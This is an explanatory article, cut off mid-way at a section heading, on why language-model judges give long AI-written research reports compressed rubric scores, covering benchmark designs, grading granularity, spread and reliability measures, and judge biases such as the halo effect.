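# Why overall rubric scores for long AI-written reports cluster in a narrow band, and how grading by subtask changes their spread

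## How long AI-written reports are graded

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a user's question with a research report thousands of words long. They search the web, read what they find and write a report with sections and citations. Companies sell this service as "deep research". To compare such systems, researchers run them all on the same set of tasks, called a benchmark, and score each report. A second language model usually does the grading, and its scores tend to cluster, partly because of how evaluators set up the grading.

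### Tasks without an answer key

Some questions have one answer that a simple program can check. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a materials-science question whose only accepted answer is "gallium nitride". An open-ended report task calls for a long document, and many different documents would do the job well. The paper's example of a badly underspecified request comes from someone who wants to move into a career with strong growth and asks what to consider. Whoever answers has to work out what the person cares about and then explore several paths.

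Suppose a city wants advice on whether to electrify its buses. One sound report might recommend replacing the whole fleet within ten years. Another might assume a tighter budget and recommend starting with the short, flat routes and waiting for batteries to get cheaper. There is no single correct answer, and the two reports may not share a single sentence. But any good report has to do certain things, such as comparing the cost with diesel, and a grader can look for those.

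Length also makes the reports harder to grade. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, Gemini's reports averaged about 7,500 words, ChatGPT's about 6,300, and Perplexity's about 1,800.

### Judges and rubrics

People can grade long AI-written reports, but slowly. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, estimate that a thorough review of one report takes 30 to 60 minutes, even for a reader with a doctorate. To compare their scoring method with human opinion, they had three experts grade four reports on each of 50 tasks, which took 225 hours. The language model they chose as grader cost about 13 cents per query. The difference matters most in training, where developers need scores for very large numbers of reports. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, say that relying only on human experts for this is prohibitively expensive.

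Most benchmarks for these reports therefore use a judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Sharma and colleagues compared 14 other benchmarks in this area and found that 11 use a judge. The other three have no open-ended tasks.

A judge can grade a report by measuring how much it overlaps with an existing document. The ReportBench benchmark does this with published survey articles, but Sharma and colleagues object that the method favors replicating the survey over giving different, equally valid answers. More often, the judge uses a rubric, a written set of criteria with points or levels. A rubric can list what every good bus report must contain without specifying what it must conclude, so it partly makes up for the missing answer key.

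Rubrics come from schools and universities. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces how they came to be used for evaluating language models. Early evaluators mostly gave each output one overall judgment, which showed little about why a model had succeeded or failed. By 2023, models such as GPT-4 were capable enough to apply detailed criteria, which made structured grading practical.

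### Three grains of grading

Evaluators can cut the grading coarsely or finely. Chen and colleagues distinguish three grains, under the names holistic, analytic and atomic.

A holistic score is a single mark that the judge gives to the whole report. As a baseline, Du and colleagues gave the judge the task and the report and asked for an overall score between 0 and 10 with a brief justification, without listing any criteria. A holistic score can also be based on a detailed rubric. The essay-rating form reproduced in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), for example, has six levels, described in terms of argument, evidence, organization and language. The rater picks one level and records no separate mark for evidence, so nobody can tell afterward how much weight the rater gave to it.

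In analytic grading, the judge scores a few broad dimensions separately. Syracuse University's *Analytic Rubrics*, a guide for teachers, describes the classic form, in which a teacher gives an essay one rating each for thesis, analysis, organization, evidence and mechanics, then adds the ratings into a final score. Evaluators of AI reports often split the dimensions further. In *ICBCBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial research reports, a typical rubric divides 100 points among four to six dimensions and their 12 to 16 sub-dimensions. The judge scores each sub-dimension and must justify the score using the report's content.

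Grading at the atomic grain splits the rubric into many small items, each a single criterion that the judge scores on its own. In the strictest version, the judge marks each item only as pass or fail, as in *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and work-related research tasks. Its score for a task is the total weight of the passed items divided by the total weight of all items, and the benchmark score is the plain average over tasks. Meituan's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes DeepResearch Bench II, a benchmark with 9,430 pass/fail items for 132 tasks, or about 71 per task. An item there passes only if the report contains the required fact or inference, and required numbers have to match explicitly.

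People use "holistic" loosely for any single number that describes a whole report, including a total that a formula computes from dimension scores. Others use it for a kind of reading. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) say in *DEER* that report quality requires "holistic, document-level judgment", and then have the judge score it through 101 separate rubric items. From here on, a holistic score is only the mark that a judge gives directly to the whole report, without showing how it weighed the parts. A computed total comes from applying a published formula to the judge's separate scores. Both may appear on a leaderboard as one number out of 100, but they compress for different reasons. The judge's habits compress both, and averaging also compresses the computed total.

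### Two designs in current use

DeepResearch Bench grades each report against a reference report on four weighted dimensions: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following (whether the report answers the task as set) and readability. Its 100 tasks cover 22 fields, half of them in Chinese and half in English, and come from people with doctorates or at least five years of experience in the field.

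The weights of the four dimensions differ from task to task. Before any grading, the judge reads the task and proposes weights several times, and the software averages the proposals. In the example in the judge's instructions, a study of whether to invest in suburban charging stations for electric cars, insight gets 0.35, comprehensiveness 0.30, instruction-following 0.20 and readability 0.15. The judge then writes weighted criteria for each dimension. For a report on remote work and commercial property, one criterion under comprehensiveness might be coverage of the effects on offices, shops and industrial space. Sharma and colleagues count about 25 criteria per task.

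Once the criteria are ready, the judge receives two reports on the same task. One is the report under test. The other is the reference, which Google's Gemini Deep Research wrote in the spring of 2025. The judge marks both from 0 to 10 on every criterion. Weighted averages turn these marks into dimension scores and then into one intermediate total for each report, and the final score is the tested report's share of the two totals:

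$$S_{\text{final}} = \frac{S_{\text{report}}}{S_{\text{report}} + S_{\text{reference}}}$$

A report that exactly matches its reference gets 0.5, which the leaderboard shows as 50, so a score of 50 doesn't mean that half the work was done. Du and colleagues added the reference because, in early trials, judges that saw one report at a time tended to give uniformly high scores. They also remove all citations before the judge reads the text, and check the sources in a separate procedure.

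ResearchRubrics uses criteria written entirely by people and has no reference report. It contains 101 prompts and 2,593 rubric items, with 20 to 43 items per prompt. One expert drafted each prompt and its items, a second reviewed them with the first until both were satisfied, and a third then checked them independently. The items cover what the user explicitly asked for and what a well-informed reader would expect anyway, such as side effects in an explanation of a medical treatment. Other items cover synthesis across sources, use of references, clarity and whether the report follows instructions.

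Every item carries a weight between −5 and +5. Negative weights belong to items that describe mistakes, such as a factual error or a long digression, and they lower the score when the judge finds the mistake. Items with a weight of 4 or 5 in either direction count as mandatory, the rest as optional. The judge returns one of three verdicts, satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, which are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. With $w_i$ for the weight of item $i$ and $m_i$ for the value of its verdict, the score for a task is

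$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}$$

The denominator is the sum of the positive weights only, so a report that satisfies every desirable item and makes none of the listed mistakes scores exactly 1. With weights of 5, 3 and −2, for example, a report that satisfies the first item, partially satisfies the second and makes the error in the third scores (5 + 1.5 − 2) / 8, or about 0.56. The label "mandatory" has no further effect on this formula, so a report that fails a mandatory item loses only that item's weight.

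Sharma and colleagues built ResearchRubrics partly in reaction to DeepResearch Bench. They object that language models produced both its criteria and its reference reports, which makes the evaluation somewhat circular. But building ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours of human work. Both benchmarks were still in use in 2026, when the Chinese technology company Meituan evaluated its research system on them, with GPT-5.5 as the judge for DeepResearch Bench and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge for ResearchRubrics. The reference reports for DeepResearch Bench were still those from 2025.

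### Stages and subtasks

A dimension such as readability or insight applies to the whole report. An evaluator can also divide the grading by stages and subtasks of the work. A stage is a major phase of the work that a report must show, such as gathering evidence or building a cost model. A subtask is a required piece of work within a stage, small enough for a judge to call it done, partly done or missing. Rubric items can be about anything, including tone, and one subtask may have several items attached to it.

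*ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can carry out a research project from start to finish, grades by stage. The design and planning part has four stages, weighted as follows: literature review (20%), research claims (20%), method design (30%) and experiment planning (30%). Each stage has its own rubric, derived from a published paper that the tested system does not see. The judge grades each stage in a separate call, using that stage's rubric, the matching entries from the paper, the system's submission and any relevant earlier work.

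*DailyReport* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday search questions, divides each user request into subtasks. For example, one user wants a list of the Chinese universities in a world top 100 and an analysis of their strengths and weaknesses. A report can produce the list without analyzing the universities well, or the reverse, so these are different subtasks. Each subtask should be atomic, which usually means it involves one type of constraint. Together, the subtasks must cover everything the user asked for, and each must trace back to the original request so that reports aren't graded on work the user never wanted. The judge then assesses each subtask separately and gives 1, 0.5 or 0 for whether the report did what the user asked.

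The bus report divides up in the same way. The city has asked whether it should electrify its fleet, and the evaluator has settled on four stages with three subtasks in each:

| Stage | Subtask 1 | Subtask 2 | Subtask 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Describe the city's routes and daily mileage | Report how electric fleets have done in other cities | Collect current prices for buses and chargers |
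| Cost model | Estimate the purchase cost, including depots | Estimate energy and maintenance costs over a bus's life | Compare the total with the cost of keeping diesel |
| Risks | Assess battery range in winter | Assess the power supply at the depots | Assess delays in delivery and funding |
| Recommendation | State a clear choice | Set out a timetable | Name the conditions that would change the advice |

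Each of the four stages counts for a quarter of the total score, split equally among its three subtasks. Each subtask therefore counts for one twelfth, as long as the evaluator combines them with a plain weighted average. The stages also build on one another. The cost model depends on the prices and mileage from the evidence stage, and a recommendation to spend public money on buses is hard to defend without a cost model.

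## What it means for scores to be compressed

Scores are compressed when they lie closer together than the differences in quality warrant. A narrow band of scores doesn't prove compression, because the reports may be similar in quality. To detect it, an evaluator needs to compare the scores with trusted ones for the same reports on the same scale, usually from human experts.

Suppose experts give three bus reports 40, 60 and 80 out of 100, and a judge gives them 72, 76 and 80. The judge puts the reports in the right order but turns each 20-point gap into a 4-point gap. A simple equation separates the ways in which a score can go wrong:

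$$y_i = a + b\,q_i + e_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the quality of report $i$ on the trusted scale, $y_i$ is the judge's score, and $e_i$ is noise, which moves the score for reasons unrelated to quality. The constants $a$ and $b$ are the same for every report. The bus scores fit the equation with $a = 64$, $b = 0.2$ and no noise.

Scores are compressed when $b$ lies between 0 and 1. They can also be inflated, which means they are too high on average, whatever their spread. The judge's scores average 76 and the experts' average 60, so the judge's are inflated by 16 points. Subtracting 16 from each of the judge's scores gives 56, 60 and 64, which corrects the average but leaves $b$ at 0.2.

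Discrimination is how reliably the scores separate better reports from worse ones, and it depends on the size of $b$ relative to the noise. If a judge shrinks the gaps between reports to a fifth of their proper size and its noise also shrinks to a fifth, it ranks reports as well as it would with both at full size.

Most direct measurements of compression come from language models grading student essays, because large collections of human-marked essays exist. These essays are usually a few hundred words long, so the exact figures may not carry over to research reports.

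### Compression and its look-alikes

Inflation and compression often occur separately. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) measured both in 18 freely downloadable models that graded 1,000 school essays from 1 to 6. Some models graded too low on average, by up to 0.49 points, and others too high, by up to 0.28. But all 18 compressed the scale, and the median model's scores were 0.62 times as spread out as the human scores. Kimi-K2.6's average was within 0.01 points of the human average, but its scores were still compressed.

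A judge's average can also be far off without affecting how well it ranks answers. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared 12 judges on Brazilian exam essays marked out of 1,000. The judges' average scores differed by up to 219 points, yet their correlations with the human marks all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. The UK AI Security Institute's *Skewed Score* framework models each score as depending on both the grader and the answer, so an evaluator can estimate how much of a low score comes from a strict judge.

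Inflation and compression are harder to separate at the top of the scale. If a judge adds 30 points to reports worth 40, 60 and 80 on a scale that ends at 100, the scores are 70, 90 and 100. The top two reports are now 10 points apart instead of 20. Subtracting 30 afterward gives 40, 60 and 70, so the best report is still 10 points too low. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes scores that are both inflated and compressed near the top of the scale, with frequent ties.

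Scores also bunch at the top when a task is too easy, which is called a ceiling. If every bus report completes all twelve subtasks, a faultless judge would give them all 100. A harder case arises when one report has a far better cost model than the others, but the rubric gives full credit for including any cost model. Experts who use the same rubric will also give every report 100, matching the judge's scores. Experts who grade freely will separate the reports, and compared with their marks, the judge's scores are compressed. The rubric causes this compression, so a better judge wouldn't fix it.

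A useless judge can also look accurate when most of the human scores are at the top of the scale. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested judges on chatbot replies that people had rated on a three-level scale for how interesting they were. In one set of conversations, 63.3% of the human labels were at the top level, so a judge that gave every reply the top mark would agree with most of the labels without distinguishing more interesting replies from less interesting ones.

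A preference for the middle of the scale is one cause of compression, but a high share of middling scores doesn't prove that a judge has this preference. In the study by Rangel and Davalos, 97% of the models' scores were 2, 3 or 4, but so were 85% of the human scores. The essays at the extremes are more informative. Human raters gave 72 essays a 5 or 6, and the median model gave the same mark to only 3% of them. A judge can also compress scores around another point, such as 80 out of 100, without favoring the middle.

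How tightly a judge's scores cluster can depend on what it is grading. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) examines Jev, a commercial classifier that picks from a fixed set of answers and writes no explanation. When Jev rated humor on a scale from 0 to 1, 58.73% of its scores fell between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 20.40% of the average human ratings. When it rated relevance, its scores were more spread out than the human ones.

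Finally, scores may cluster because the systems are similar in quality. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analyzed 350,000 scores from benchmarks of chatbot answers. Among ten current frontier models, differences between systems accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in scores on three of the four question sets. The scores alone can't show whether these models are about equally good or the judges missed real differences.

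On identical questions from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, Anand replaced a generic 0–5 rubric with the benchmark's own instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers. The share of score variation due to differences between systems rose from 4.8% to 8.4%, so the original grading had hidden part of those differences. Anand also built a check for the opposite error, where grading shows differences that don't exist, by collecting extra answers from twelve systems with identical settings. The true difference between such copies is zero, so a grading method that produces large gaps between them is measuring noise.

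### Range, standard deviation, ties and slope

The range is the highest score minus the lowest. It's easy to read, but it depends on only two systems and tends to grow as more are added. Ranges from different benchmarks are also hard to compare. When Liu and colleagues selected pairs of reports that were hard to tell apart, they allowed a gap of up to 10 points on DeepResearch Bench but 30 on ResearcherBench. ResearcherBench usually has only a few rubric items per question, so one or two items can change a score by many points.

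The standard deviation uses every score. For $n$ scores with average $\bar y$, it is

$$s_y = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) treats a judge's scores as compressed when their standard deviation is below that of the human scores. When Llama-3.1-70B graded the content of essays by English learners using a full rubric, its average score was 0.02 points from the human average on a five-point scale, but its standard deviation was 0.71, compared with 0.99 for the human scores.

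Noise also increases the standard deviation. A judge that assigned marks at random could match the human standard deviation, but its marks would carry no information about quality. Human marks contain noise too, so part of a judge's apparent shortfall in spread may come from inconsistent human marking. Kucia and colleagues had only one reference score per essay, which they say makes it hard to separate model error from legitimate disagreement.

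The share of ties is the number of pairs of reports with equal scores divided by the total number of pairs, which is $n(n-1)/2$ for $n$ reports. If a judge gives six of ten reports an 8 and the other four a 7, then 15 + 6 = 21 of the 45 pairs are tied, or 47%. This judge's measured accuracy depends heavily on whether ties count as correct.

The slope estimates $b$ directly. It is the average rise in the judge's score when the trusted score rises by one point:

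$$\hat b = \frac{\sum_i (q_i-\bar q)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum_i (q_i-\bar q)^2} = r\,\frac{s_y}{s_q}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores, and $s_y$ and $s_q$ are their standard deviations. The random judge has a slope of about 0 because $r$ is about 0. In the bus example, $r$ is 1 but the slope is 0.2, so a high correlation doesn't rule out compression.

A judge's scores can also show larger differences than a human's. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compares a judge with one human rater on 20 pairs of code samples, each a raw version and a tidied one. The two ranked the samples similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.77, but the gap in the judge's scores was 2.8 times as large. It isn't clear which was more accurate.

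### Gaps and noise

None of these measures shows whether a gap between two systems is larger than chance would produce. For that, the evaluator divides the gap by its standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the gap. If systems A and B have average scores with independent errors, the result is

$$z = \frac{\bar y_A - \bar y_B}{\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}}$$

A value of about 2 is the usual threshold for ruling out chance.

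Suppose three systems score 7.0, 7.2 and 7.4 out of 10, each with a standard error of 0.05. Three others score 40, 55 and 70 out of 100, each with a standard error of 20.

| | 7.0, 7.2, 7.4 | 40, 55, 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.4 | 30 |
| Gap between neighbors | 0.2 | 15 |
| Standard error of that gap | 0.07 | 28.3 |
| Gap divided by standard error | 2.8 | 0.5 |

The narrow scores distinguish the systems better. They would span only 4 points on a 100-point scale, but each system is clearly ahead of the next. In the wide set, the best and worst systems are only 1.1 standard errors apart, so a second round of grading could easily reverse their order.

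Reliability sums up a whole set of systems in one number:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\delta^2}$$

The between-system variance $\sigma_s^2$ measures how much the systems' true averages differ, and $\sigma_\delta^2$ is the error variance, the squared standard error of one system's score. The variance of the observed scores includes both. For the narrow set it is 0.04, of which 0.0025 is error, so the reliability is 0.0375 / 0.04, or about 0.94. For the wide set it is 225, less than the 400 that errors alone would produce on average. The best estimates of the between-system variance and the reliability are therefore both zero, although three systems are too few for a precise estimate.

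The result depends on what the evaluator counts as error. Anand breaks the error variance down as follows, for a score averaged over $T$ tasks, $J$ judges and $R$ repeated runs:

$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{V_{\text{task}}}{T} + \frac{V_{\text{judge}}}{J} + \frac{V_{\text{both}}}{TJ} + \frac{V_{\text{run}}}{TJR}$$

The variance $V_{\text{task}}$ arises because systems are good at different tasks, and $V_{\text{judge}}$ because judges favor different systems. $V_{\text{both}}$ covers combinations of the two, and $V_{\text{run}}$ is variation between runs. Adding tasks shrinks every term except the one with $V_{\text{judge}}$. With a single judge, reliability therefore can't exceed $\sigma_s^2/(\sigma_s^2 + V_{\text{judge}})$, no matter how many tasks the benchmark has. Anand estimates this limit at 0.798 for MT-Bench with current judges.

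Running one judge repeatedly does not reveal most of this error. Kishore (2026) shows this in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* using simulated ratings of short texts. Five runs of the same model with the same prompt agreed closely, at 0.91 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When Kishore also counted the choice of prompt and model as sources of error, the reliability of a single rating was 0.74. In Anand's experiment, the software that relayed requests to the judges had stored earlier answers and returned them for 99.8% of the repeats, so the variation between runs looked like zero until Anand noticed.

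Anand's formula doesn't count differences in strictness between judges as error. A strict judge who grades every system lowers all the scores together, so the ranking stays the same. Kishore gives a second formula that counts these differences as error, for cases where the level of a score matters, such as a pass mark or a comparison between studies with different judges.

High reliability also doesn't make the scores accurate, because a consistent bias can raise reliability. When Kishore built a preference for longer texts into the simulated judges, the preference increased the variance that the formula attributes to real differences between texts.

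In practice, small gaps on judged benchmarks are often less reliable than the one in the example. Anand gives 7.4 against 7.2 on MT-Bench as a typical published claim of progress. With 30 questions, one judge and one run, two systems on MT-Bench would have to differ by about 0.63 points on a 0–5 scale before the gap could be distinguished from noise. Anand collected 60 improvements from published papers, and their median was 0.28.

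A wide range of scores doesn't guarantee that neighboring models can be told apart. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the uncertainty in the scores is small compared with the full range but about as large as the typical gap between neighboring models. For the same reason, *FinResearchBench II* (2026) ranks ten commercial research products in tiers and doesn't claim that every neighboring pair differs.

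Evaluators can reduce the noise by comparing systems task by task, since a hard task tends to lower every system's score. *Autorubric* (2026) does this for three deep research systems on 65 questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the paired difference between the top two systems was significant even though their uncertainty ranges overlapped. The difference was not significant with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge.

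In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether spread or noise matters more when developers rely on a benchmark. They trained small models on 25 collections of text and checked whether the ranking of these models predicted the ranking of larger ones trained on the same collections. The ratio of spread to noise in a benchmark's scores predicted how well the two rankings matched, with a correlation of 0.79, while neither spread nor noise alone predicted it well. These were standard benchmarks scored without a judge, and the noise came from fluctuations during training, but the same reasoning applies to judged reports.

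### Stretching the scale

Stretching the scale widens the gaps between scores but doesn't make the systems easier to tell apart. If an evaluator maps 7.0 to 0 and 7.4 to 100, the three systems score 0, 50 and 100. This multiplies both the gaps and the standard errors by 250, so each score's standard error rises from 0.05 to 12.5. The gap of 50 divided by its standard error of 17.7 is 2.8, the same as before. The reliability doesn't change either, and tied reports stay tied. If the software had rounded the original scores to whole numbers, all three systems would have had a 7, and stretching the scale couldn't have separated them.

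Rangel and Davalos tried a more flexible version with real scores. They used 100 human-graded essays to redraw the boundaries between one model's marks so that they better matched the human scale. Of the essays that deserved a 5 or 6, the model had originally given 9% a mark that high. The new boundaries raised this to 53% and spread the scores out more, but also made them less accurate. The share of scores that were wrong by two or more points rose from 6.6% to 19.6%, and overall agreement with the human raters fell slightly.

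A judge asked to grade on a different scale from the start produces new scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, found that the numerical range in the instructions systematically affects the scores. The evaluator has to test whether the new scores discriminate better.

### When the human labels are noisy

The study by Rao and Callison-Burch shows how to use the slope and what can distort it. One of its test sets contained 258 essays by learners of English in grades 8 to 12. Two trained raters had marked each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, such as grammar and vocabulary. The human label for each trait was the average of the two marks, rounded to a whole level, which made 1,548 labels in total. Three language models and two versions of Jev served as judges and graded the same traits.

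When the human label rose by one level, the judges' marks rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 levels on average, which is the slope of their marks on the labels. The judges were also harsh. One version of Jev placed the essays 1.25 levels too low on average and matched the label exactly only 13.4% of the time. Raising all its marks by one level increased this to 50.4%. But the scores were still compressed, because adding a constant doesn't change the slope except where marks reach the end of the scale.

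A slope below 1 doesn't by itself prove compression, because the human labels contain errors. An essay with a label of 5 may have had two generous raters. On average, essays with very high labels are a little worse than their labels suggest, and essays with very low labels a little better. A perfect judge would therefore give marks closer to the middle than the labels. If $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance of true quality and $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of the label errors, the expected slope is

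$$\hat b \approx b\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_u^2}$$

Random noise in the judge's own marks scatters the points around the line but doesn't flatten it.

To see how much the human errors matter, Rao and Callison-Burch calculated the slope of one rater's marks on the other's. It was 0.50, although both raters were trained and used the same scale. The study compares the judges' marks with the average of two raters, which contains less error than a single rater's mark. A judge with one rater's noise and no compression should therefore have a slope above 0.50, so comparing the judges' slopes with 0.50 understates how much the judges compress their marks.

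If the two raters' errors are independent and equally large, a slope of 0.50 means that one rater's error variance equals the variance of true quality. Averaging two raters halves the error variance, so the expected slope for an uncompressed judge is 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, if we ignore the rounding of the labels. Dividing the judges' slopes by 0.67 gives a rough estimate of $b$ between about 0.4 and 0.7.

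Rounding also raised the labels by 0.23 levels on average, because the two raters' average fell exactly halfway between levels in 46.8% of cases and was rounded up. When Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the comparison with the unrounded averages, the five judges were still too harsh, by 0.54 to 1.04 levels.

Despite the compression, one version of Jev ranked the essays about as well as a single rater did. Its rank correlation with the two raters' average was 0.481, and the raters' correlation with each other was 0.483. This comparison again favors the judge, because an average is less noisy than one rater's scores.

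Sunkavalli dealt with label noise differently. On the Brazilian essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Errors in the human marks would produce some of this pattern even without compression, so Sunkavalli also used four sets of English essays that two people had marked independently. Grouping the essays by the first rater's marks and comparing the judges with the second rater kept errors in the first rater's marks from distorting the comparison. The compression remained on two of the sets and disappeared on a third. On the fourth, a set of long narrative essays, the judges exaggerated the differences between weak and strong essays.

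## Why judges give most reports similar marks, and what changes that

A judge may give most reports similar marks for several reasons, and each may need a different fix. The judge may see only one report at a time, use only a few of the marks on the scale, or avoid extreme marks. Its general impression of a report may affect its marks on every criterion. It may also describe a serious fault and still give a high mark. Most of the evidence comes from judges that graded chatbot answers or scientific papers, so the exact figures may not hold for long research reports.

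### Grading without a comparison

A bus report that covers costs in two paragraphs may look adequate until the reader sees one with a full cost model. A judge that grades reports one at a time never makes that comparison. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach and colleagues had 12 judges rate a preferred and a rejected answer to each of 5,000 prompts. Each judge rated every answer on its own, ten times. On a ten-point scale, the preferred answers nearly always scored high, often above 8, and the rejected answers scored only slightly lower. Two judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, gave the rejected answers 7 to 8 on average.

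Many pairs of answers ended in ties. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B agreed with GPT-4's preference in 50.1% of pairs if a tie counts as a failure, and in 92.6% if a tie counts as correct. It therefore gave both answers the same score in 42.5% of pairs and preferred the answer GPT-4 had rejected in only 7.4%.

Girrbach and colleagues attribute the high marks to judges grading each answer alone, since most answers seem strong with nothing to compare them to. This part of their study doesn't test that explanation directly, because the judges never saw two answers together. But the explanation fits the uniformly high scores that Du and colleagues saw before they added reference reports to DeepResearch Bench.

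All 12 judges are older open models, and newer studies give mixed results. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) compares human reviewers of scientific manuscripts with two models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, which are also older. On average, the human reviewers gave clearly rejected manuscripts 3.4, borderline ones 5.4 and clearly accepted ones 6.8. When the models read only the text, their averages for every group fell between 7.0 and 7.2, a spread of at most 0.2 points, compared with 3.4 for the human reviewers. Adding the figures raised Qwen2.5-VL's marks by 0.5 to 0.9 points, and it then gave its highest average, 8.1, to a group of manuscripts that the human reviewers had rated 5.6.

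*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used much stronger judges: gpt-5.6-sol, qwen3.8-max and grok-4.5. Nine AI models each worked on 178 requests that users had sent to a commercial research assistant, for a total of 1,602 runs. The judges graded each run separately. They read the final answer and a digest of the work, opened the output files, and gave marks from 0 to 10 on up to eight dimensions, plus a separate overall mark.

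The nine models' average overall marks ranged from 2.78 to 8.04, so current judges do give low marks when the work fails badly. The 258 runs that ended early averaged 2.18, but a banner in the judges' materials marked them as cut off, so the judges didn't have to notice this themselves. The five best models' averages ranged only from 6.96 to 8.04. No human scored any of the runs, so we don't know whether the top five models' marks should be further apart.

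### Few usable points on the scale

If a judge uses only the marks from 7 to 9, a ten-point scale works like a three-point scale. Small inconsistencies then matter more, because a change of one mark can move an answer from the bottom of the used range to the middle. In the ten repeated ratings that Girrbach and colleagues collected, even the most consistent judges gave their most frequent mark only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time.

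A longer scale should produce fewer ties, but the judge may not separate the tied answers correctly. Comparing the agreement figures for the five-point and ten-point scales can show whether it does. The lenient figure minus the strict one is the share of ties, and 100% minus the lenient figure is the share of pairs in the wrong order.

| Judge and scale | Correct order | Tied | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
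| Llama 70B, 5 points | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B, 10 points | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 70B, 5 points | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 70B, 10 points | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 5 points | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 10 points | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The longer scale reduced ties for all three judges. For Llama, the share of correctly ordered pairs rose by 11.1 percentage points and the share of wrongly ordered pairs by 4.3, so the finer scores carried some information. For InternLM, the two shares rose by 17.4 and 17.8 points, about what breaking the ties at random would have produced. Qwen2.5 gained slightly more wrongly ordered pairs than correctly ordered ones. A longer scale can therefore spread scores out without making them more accurate.

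Ties are also common with newer judges. K-Bench's scale has 11 marks, but when the same judge graded the two leading models on the same task, it gave them the same overall mark in 39.1% of 534 comparisons. In some of these ties, the two may really have been equally good.

### One impression behind every criterion

A judge asked for several marks may base them all on one general impression. A report with fluent prose may then get high marks for evidence too. Psychologists call this the halo effect when human raters do it.

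*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely judges' marks on different criteria agree in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chatbot queries. Four judges compared each answer with one from a baseline model and marked it on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation between the marks was above 0.93. Some correlation is expected, because good answers are often good in several ways. But completeness and conciseness should often conflict, so their marks should be less closely correlated than this.

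When Feuer and colleagues had the judge mark the criteria one at a time, the raw marks changed considerably but the ranking of the models stayed the same, so separate questions didn't solve the problem.

They also tested how well the five marks predict the overall verdict, using the equation

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the verdict on answer $i$, $f_{ij}$ is its mark on criterion $j$, the constants $\beta_j$ are weights fitted to the data, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the verdict that the marks don't explain. A second version also included squares and products of the marks. For GPT-4o-mini, 26.2% of the variation in the verdicts remained unexplained. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, 70.8% remained unexplained when the model reasoned before answering, and about 90% when it didn't.

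This result is hard to explain by a halo effect alone. If one impression determined both the marks and the verdict, the five marks should predict the verdict closely. Noise in individual verdicts may explain part of the mismatch. The software also recorded "no preference" whenever it couldn't extract a verdict from the judge's text.

In *What makes the whole?*, Bhat and Varma found a much closer connection between part marks and overall marks. They tested four models with three prompts each on summaries, dialogues and essays. The part marks explained 75.5% to 93.4% of the variation in the overall marks. But the judges weighted the traits very differently from people. Their agreement with people on the traits' order of importance was between −0.07 and 0.20, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

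Bhat and Varma also damaged specific traits in the texts to see how the marks would change. They concluded that a judge's overall mark can be predictable from its part marks without being sensitive to the damage. So even if a judge's overall mark for bus reports equals a weighted sum of the part marks, it may not fall when someone removes the evidence. The structure of the rubric explained 17 times as much of the variation in how the judges combined marks as the choice of model did, so changing the rubric may have more effect than switching judges.

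K-Bench's judges did separate some criteria. Leaving out ties, claude-opus-5 beat gpt-5.6-sol in 73% of comparisons on tool use but only 17% on honesty. One of the three judges was gpt-5.6-sol itself, which marked claude-opus-5 much more harshly than the other two did. But neither uniform harshness nor a single overall impression would produce opposite results on two criteria. The halo effect therefore seems to depend on the judge and the rubric, and the correlations from Arena-Hard Auto shouldn't be taken as typical of current judges.

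### Faults that barely change the mark

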